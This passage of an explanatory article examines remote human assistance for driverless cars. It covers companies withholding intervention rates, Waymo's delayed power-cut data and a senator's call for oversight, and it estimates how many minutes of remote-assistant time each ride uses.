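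None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in, according to Markey's office. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies. Waymo withheld its request rate as confidential but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6%. This shows that the type of help changed, but the total number of requests may not have fallen.

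Without the request rate, the staffing figures can't show whether assistants have too much or too little to do. Suppose each assistant has 23 vehicles and spends a minute on each request. If the vehicles run unaided for 30 minutes between requests, the assistant is busy 74% of the time and has little spare time if requests surge, compared with 13% of the time if the vehicles run unaided for three hours.

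Waymo was also slow to release data on the power cut. At a hearing on January 9, 2026, it refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, and it published its count of stops three weeks later. In March it declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it had per vehicle or how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

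### How much driving work is left?

The figures show that remote assistance takes far less time than driving, which occupies a person for the whole ride. With seventy people on duty at all times, assistants work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so each ride took about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's shift, including time spent waiting for requests.

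This estimate leaves out the staff who talk to riders, retrieve stranded cars and maintain the fleet. It also leaves out work the operator doesn't pay for, such as when a firefighter moves a stalled car or a driver has to get around it. This extra work could be large during a power cut, but the total would have to be very large to cancel out the saving across millions of ordinary rides.

A driverless car relieves the rider of the whole driving task if she would otherwise have driven herself. If she would have taken a taxi, it removes the taxi driver's work instead.
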